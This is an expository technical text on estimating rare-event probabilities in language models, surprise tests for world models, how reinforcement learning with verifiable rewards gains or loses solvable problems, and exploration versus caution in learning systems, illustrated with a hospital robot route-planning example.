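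*Splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps:

P(event) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

Six steps with a probability of 10% each have a combined probability of one in a million. In the ideal case, 1,000 samples per step would give an estimate with a typical error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need more than 18 million outputs for the same precision.

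In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to partly written texts. At several points during generation, they group the texts by how likely each seems to lead to the event. They copy texts in small, promising groups and drop some from large, ordinary ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. If they split a text with a weight of 1/1,000 into ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 1/10,000. They prove that the estimate is right on average however they group the texts.

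In one test, researchers estimated how often a small story-writing model would continue a certain opening with a toxic story. About a million direct samples gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, one version of their method averaged 1.25 in 100,000, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.07 in 100,000. The close match is partly luck, because the reference rate is based on only about 13 toxic stories and has a typical error of 28%.

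The method's most precise version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but it returned zero in just 3% of runs, whereas direct sampling with the same budget would do so in about 84%. With random groups, the method returned zero in 91% of runs, so a single run can be unreliable even though the method is right on average.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sampled in a way that favours rare outputs, then corrected for it. If the altered sampling makes an output 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as 1/1,000. They used this to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than 4.2 million direct samples would allow. But when they doubled the number of sampling steps, some of the smallest estimates changed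 by nearly 100%, so these are probably right only to the order of magnitude.

Some of the unusual outputs repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gave these a high probability, though nobody would write them in a story, so searches for rare outputs can also reveal the opposite mistake.

Researchers also need a way to score these estimates. An ordinary logarithmic error is infinite for an estimate of zero, however small the true probability. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p,

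loss = ∫<sub>q</sub><sup>p</sup> (t − q) / (t + ε)<sup>α</sup> dt

The small number ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how heavily to penalise estimates that are too low. The score is *proper*, meaning that someone minimises their expected loss by reporting the probability they actually believe. If ε is a hundredth of q, and we rescale the loss so that only the relative error matters, the results are:

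| Estimate | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| Zero | 16 | 95 |

Parulekar and Liu compared methods for estimating how often a network's top prediction is a certain token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched through inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens. An older method based on the network's internal activations avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high. Their own method, which applies splitting to these activations, had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. It scored best or tied for best when the scoring parameter α was 1.5. The older method scored best when α was 2, which penalises high estimates less.

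The tests used networks with only one to four layers, and some activations that the splitting method reaches may not correspond to any real text. The reference values are uncertain too. For a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion random inputs produce only about four examples, so the reference has a typical error of 48%.

Which errors matter most depends on the purpose. In a safety audit, a probability estimate that is too low can hide a danger. In a test of whether a model treats the unseen as impossible, such an estimate can make the model seem to have ruled out an event to which it only assigns a low probability.

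### Surprise tests for world models

Some world models predict a *latent state*, a list of numbers that summarises the next image, instead of the image itself. Researchers can test these models by showing them an event and measuring their *surprise*, the distance between the predicted latent state and the actual one. The idea comes from studies of infants, who may look longer at events that violate their expectations.

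*LeWorldModel* (2026) measures a model's surprise in three simulated environments when an object suddenly jumps to a random place and when it suddenly changes colour. Surprise rose significantly after the jumps in all three environments, but the rise after colour changes was smaller and not significant, so the model did not respond equally to every unusual event. Still, a colour change is a weak control for an unseen but possible movement, because the model may represent position better than colour.

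In *No Gaussian Required*, Boylan and Hokamp (2026) replaced either the action or the outcome in a recorded transition with one from another clip. Surprise was higher for the altered transition than for the real one in at least 99.95% of clips. But the test included no unseen transitions that are possible, so a model that found everything unfamiliar equally surprising could also pass.

The size of the surprise is also hard to interpret. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, swapping the action multiplied the prediction error by 274 for one model and 82 for another, but the second model planned better, succeeding 79% of the time against 66% for the first. Boylan and Hokamp warn against comparing such ratios between models, because a model with a tiny normal error can have a huge ratio without predicting better.

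Even with matched videos, the result can depend on where researchers measure surprise. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared average surprise over the whole picture with average surprise over the area where the physical violation was visible. The test used an early version of a model trained on video from cameras worn by young children. The two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. The whole-picture measure was right for 66 pairs and the smaller-area measure for 71, so both did slightly worse than guessing.

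By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, but they had agreed about as often before training began, so their agreement is not evidence that a model understands physics. In one example from another set of videos, three models' surprise in the area of the violation was higher for the possible event, perhaps because an object moved there only in the possible video. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found that surprise followed nearly the same pattern in possible and impossible videos, so a little noise can change which average is higher.

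A surprise test could detect the mistake if it included possible transitions that are missing from the training data, such as the outcomes of alternative actions run from a saved simulator state. Suppose the average surprise is 1 for familiar transitions, 9 for unseen possible ones and 10 for impossible ones. The model would barely distinguish a corridor that no robot had tried from a wall, even though its surprise is ten times higher for impossible transitions than for familiar ones.

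## Can reinforcement learning or active experiment correct it?

A model that wrongly treats an action as impossible can correct the mistake by trying the action and succeeding, but the mistake makes it unlikely to try. If a hospital's route planner estimates that routes through an unused corridor have almost no chance of success, it sends no robots there, and no new records can correct the estimate.

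*Reinforcement learning* trains a system on the results of its own attempts. For language models, developers often use *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks each answer and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one common algorithm, GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and training compares the results:

signal for an answer = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

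If one of 16 answers is right, its signal is about 3.9 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26, so training makes the right answer more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the signals are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. (A small number added to the denominator prevents a division by zero.)

| Probability of a right answer | Chance of at least one in 1,000 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
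|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 30,000 |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 3 million |

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the questions that most need new ways of reasoning provide no training signal.

Training on other questions can still help, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) measured how often this is enough, using physics problems on which a model is likely to apply the wrong formula. An eight-billion-parameter model learned all 10 of the physical mechanisms that it had got right in more than 10% of its attempts before training. It learned only 6 of the 32 that it had got right in fewer than 0.5% of its attempts.

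### Questions gained and lost

A softmax model gives every possible answer a probability above zero, so every answer is strictly in its support. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a model's *empirical support* as the set of questions it answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. If a model fails a question in all 8,192 attempts, its true success rate on that question could still be as high as 0.037%, or one in 2,700, at 95% confidence by the rule of three.

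They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, factual questions, logic and programming. Every model except OLMo 2 had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other questions. They tested OLMo 2 only on mathematics, with 256 attempts at each question.

| Model after reinforcement learning | Parameters | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
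|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost the ability to solve more questions than it gained, though accuracy on a single attempt usually rose. One ProRL model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. On a leg-counting task, its first-try accuracy rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts per question, the original model solved 40% of the questions and the trained one only 30%.

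Chance can move a rarely solved question in or out of the set, but it should do so about equally in both directions, so it can't plausibly explain a split of 175 to 48. A split as uneven as Phi-4's 23 to 16 would occur by chance about a third of the time, so it is weak evidence of a net loss.

The original models could also solve most of the questions already, so they had more to lose than to gain. Before ProRL v2's training, the model could solve 2,563 questions and could not solve 841. After training, it could no longer solve 175 of the first group (7%) but could solve 48 of the second (6%). That is a net loss, but comparing only the counts understates how often the model learned to solve questions it couldn't solve before.

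Some of the lost "solutions" may have been lucky guesses, because many of the checks look only at the final answer. Every answer in AIME, one of the mathematics tests, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost always find the right one within 8,192 attempts.

In theory, reinforcement learning needn't lose any right answers that the original model could give. Wu and colleagues show that an ideal update, applied to each question separately, multiplies the probability of every right answer to that question by the same factor. An update strong enough to raise a success rate from 1% to 50% would raise a success rate of one in a million to about one in 10,000. Real training uses only a few attempts per question, and changing the parameters for one question affects others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to questions that the original model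 solves only occasionally, where training narrows the model to one kind of answer and can drop the rare successful ones.

Wu and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same dataset, either by imitating worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning produced a net loss on four of six benchmarks, and imitation produced none. On Minerva, one of those four, reinforcement learning scored 41% on the first try and imitation scored 36%, but after 256 tries imitation scored 67% and reinforcement learning 55%.

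### Evidence of new abilities

In ProRL, reinforcement learning extended what the model could do on some tasks. On a box-moving puzzle, the original model solved 34.5% of the problems with 16,384 attempts at each, and the trained model solved 49.2%. On a graph-colouring task, the original model solved none of the problems on the first try and 90% within 4,096 tries, while the trained model solved 88% on the first try and all of them within eight.

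Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have helped the model combine skills it already partly had. Suppose a solution needs six steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. The chance of getting all six right is then one in a million. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, that chance rises to 53%, even if the model never completed a long solution during training.

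Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested this idea in an artificial language where they could check every step. One rule might allow "ae" to become "c", and another "bc" to become "a". They first trained a small network on single steps like these. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to write out every step on the harder problems.

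The original network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After long training, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", which overtook single steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training. The network could solve 60% of the problems in the training mixture without shortcuts, and none were as hard as those in the two hardest groups, so it could learn from easier problems before it could solve harder ones.

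Learning from failures also helped. A method that only imitates successful attempts improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, but it soon levelled off and produced many invalid shortcuts. Imitation copies any invalid steps that a successful attempt contains. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of steps that are common in failures, so it reduced the opposite mistake of treating impossible steps as possible.

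The result also held when Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, had to simplify logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved the problems that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required.

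Newer studies of larger models disagree about how common such gains are. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the original models they were trained from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or answering more reliably. Problems that the original model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy, after subtracting losses of the same kind. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just five held up when Yang sampled more answers or checked the reasoning.

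*AuXSpec* (2026) found much larger gains with a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal descriptions of what programs should do. Given 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 33 of 300 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. A problem with no success in 256 attempts could still have a success rate of about 1%, so the starting model might have solved some of the 33 with more attempts. But it solved 85.7% of problems with 256 attempts, while the trained model solved 88.2% with just eight.

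*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reconciles gains and losses with a theorem. Given enough attempts, the original model must overtake the trained one if training damages performance on a broad range of hard questions, but not otherwise. None of these experiments covers the largest commercial models, so they don't establish the limits of reinforcement learning.

### From caution to exploration

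An *exploration bonus* adds the uncertainty margin that pessimism subtracts, which reverses the order of the three hospital routes discussed earlier:

| Route | Logged trips | Estimate | With penalty | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10,000 | 70% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| East | 20 | 85% | 54.6% | 115.4% |
| West | 3 | 100% | 21.6% | 178.4% |

The planner now tries the west route first. After a few failures lower that route's score, the planner moves on to the east route, which is the best. A route with no logged trips has an unlimited bonus, so the planner will try it at least once. If a wall blocks that route, the route's score falls to 68% after four failures, below the main route's.

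A route that works half the time has a 6% chance of failing four times in a row. Many methods therefore let the bonus for a neglected route grow slowly as the system uses other routes, so the system eventually tries it again.

A system trained offline with pessimism may explore too little when it starts to act. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared cautious and optimistic policies in simulated control tasks. The most cautious policy did best when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic did best when the task's dynamics and rewards changed. The same reversal occurred in four other settings.

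The paper's method, HiP3, therefore doesn't choose a level of caution in advance. It trains a pool of policies offline, ranging from cautious to optimistic. Once the system can act, HiP3 chooses among them at every step using

score = predicted reward in this state + ω × uncertainty about that prediction

A larger ω means more exploration. The uncertainty shrinks as a policy gains experience in similar states, and the chosen policy keeps learning from the results. HiP3 had the best average performance on both unchanged and changed tasks. But its bonus rewards trying a little-used policy, so it may not lead to an action that every policy in the pool avoids.

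### Choosing informative actions

Trying things at random can also leave important possibilities untested. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, study world models written as programs. In one simulated world, a software team can ship features, fix bugs or tidy up its code. Shipping adds "technical debt", and debt causes new bugs according to

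new bugs = debt / k, rounded down

The learner has to find k and three other unknown numbers. Whether k is 5 or 6, no bugs appear before debt reaches 5, so every transition before that fits both values.

The learner started with 108 candidate rules and eliminated each one that made a wrong prediction. With random actions, it took an average of 14.7 transitions to find the right rule, and it never settled two of the five test cases within the step limit. Those two had a high k, and it failed on them because random actions rarely built up enough debt. An active learner chose the actions on which the remaining rules disagreed most and broke ties by shipping features. It settled all five cases, in an average of 11.2 transitions.

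The averages probably understate the advantage, since the two unsettled cases have no true finishing time. But the designers helped the active learner by telling it to prefer shipping, and the right rule was always among its 108 candidates. If the true effect of debt had followed some other formula, choosing better actions could have eliminated every candidate without revealing the right formula.

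A larger model didn't make up for uninformative data. When language models had only randomly chosen transitions from which to write the rules as a program, a seven-billion-parameter model's program predicted 43% of the test transitions correctly, and a 30-billion-parameter model's program predicted 33%. When the smaller model was given the rules in words, its program predicted all of them correctly.

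### Learning how to experiment from passive data

A system can't learn the result of an untried action from passive data, but it can learn how to find out. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained a network to imitate an expert in small artificial worlds. Each world had five variables, and the links between them changed with each episode. The expert first set each variable in turn and recorded what happened, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible.

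In the training data, changing D never affected E, directly or indirectly. A learner that mistook this for a law would never use D to control E. In the test worlds, D was the strongest influence on E. The network set each variable in turn, discovered the new link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules based on correlations or on the largest change it had observed.

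The training data included changes to D but not this effect. In a second experiment with ten variables, the network also learned to test only the variables that a cue marked as relevant, including combinations it had never tested before.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. One property of an object (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward, and the model had to find out which by changing objects. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. The model could still discover that the third property determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

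This strategy works only if the system can act at test time. Watching the variables without setting them was not enough. The system also needs enough trials to test the relevant actions, and it must be able to observe and remember the results. In these experiments, the possible actions were few and fixed, and the worlds had no feedback loops. A hospital robot might have thousands of possible actions, and one bad trial could end the experiment.

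### When trying is dangerous

Sometimes someone else has already done the experiment. As Lampinen and colleagues note, experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who reads the paper instead of running the study. If a technician drove a robot into the closed corridor last year and wrote down what happened, the planner can learn from that report without repeating the test.

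Running altered actions in a simulator can also supply the failures missing from robot demonstrations. But these experiments only reveal the simulator's rules. If its designer drew a wall across a corridor that is open in reality, every simulated robot will fail there. Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program if it runs properly and respects stated constraints, but they warn that this doesn't prove its rules match the real world.

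A smaller trial can also limit the harm. Allergists can test for a suspected penicillin allergy by putting a tiny amount of the drug on the skin before giving a dose. A hospital can send an empty robot down the corridor at night, at low speed, with someone ready to stop it.

Such a trial can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Suppose the corridor has a 1% chance of being open, and an open corridor would save ten minutes on each of the next 1,000 trips. The test would take about five minutes and save 100 on average.
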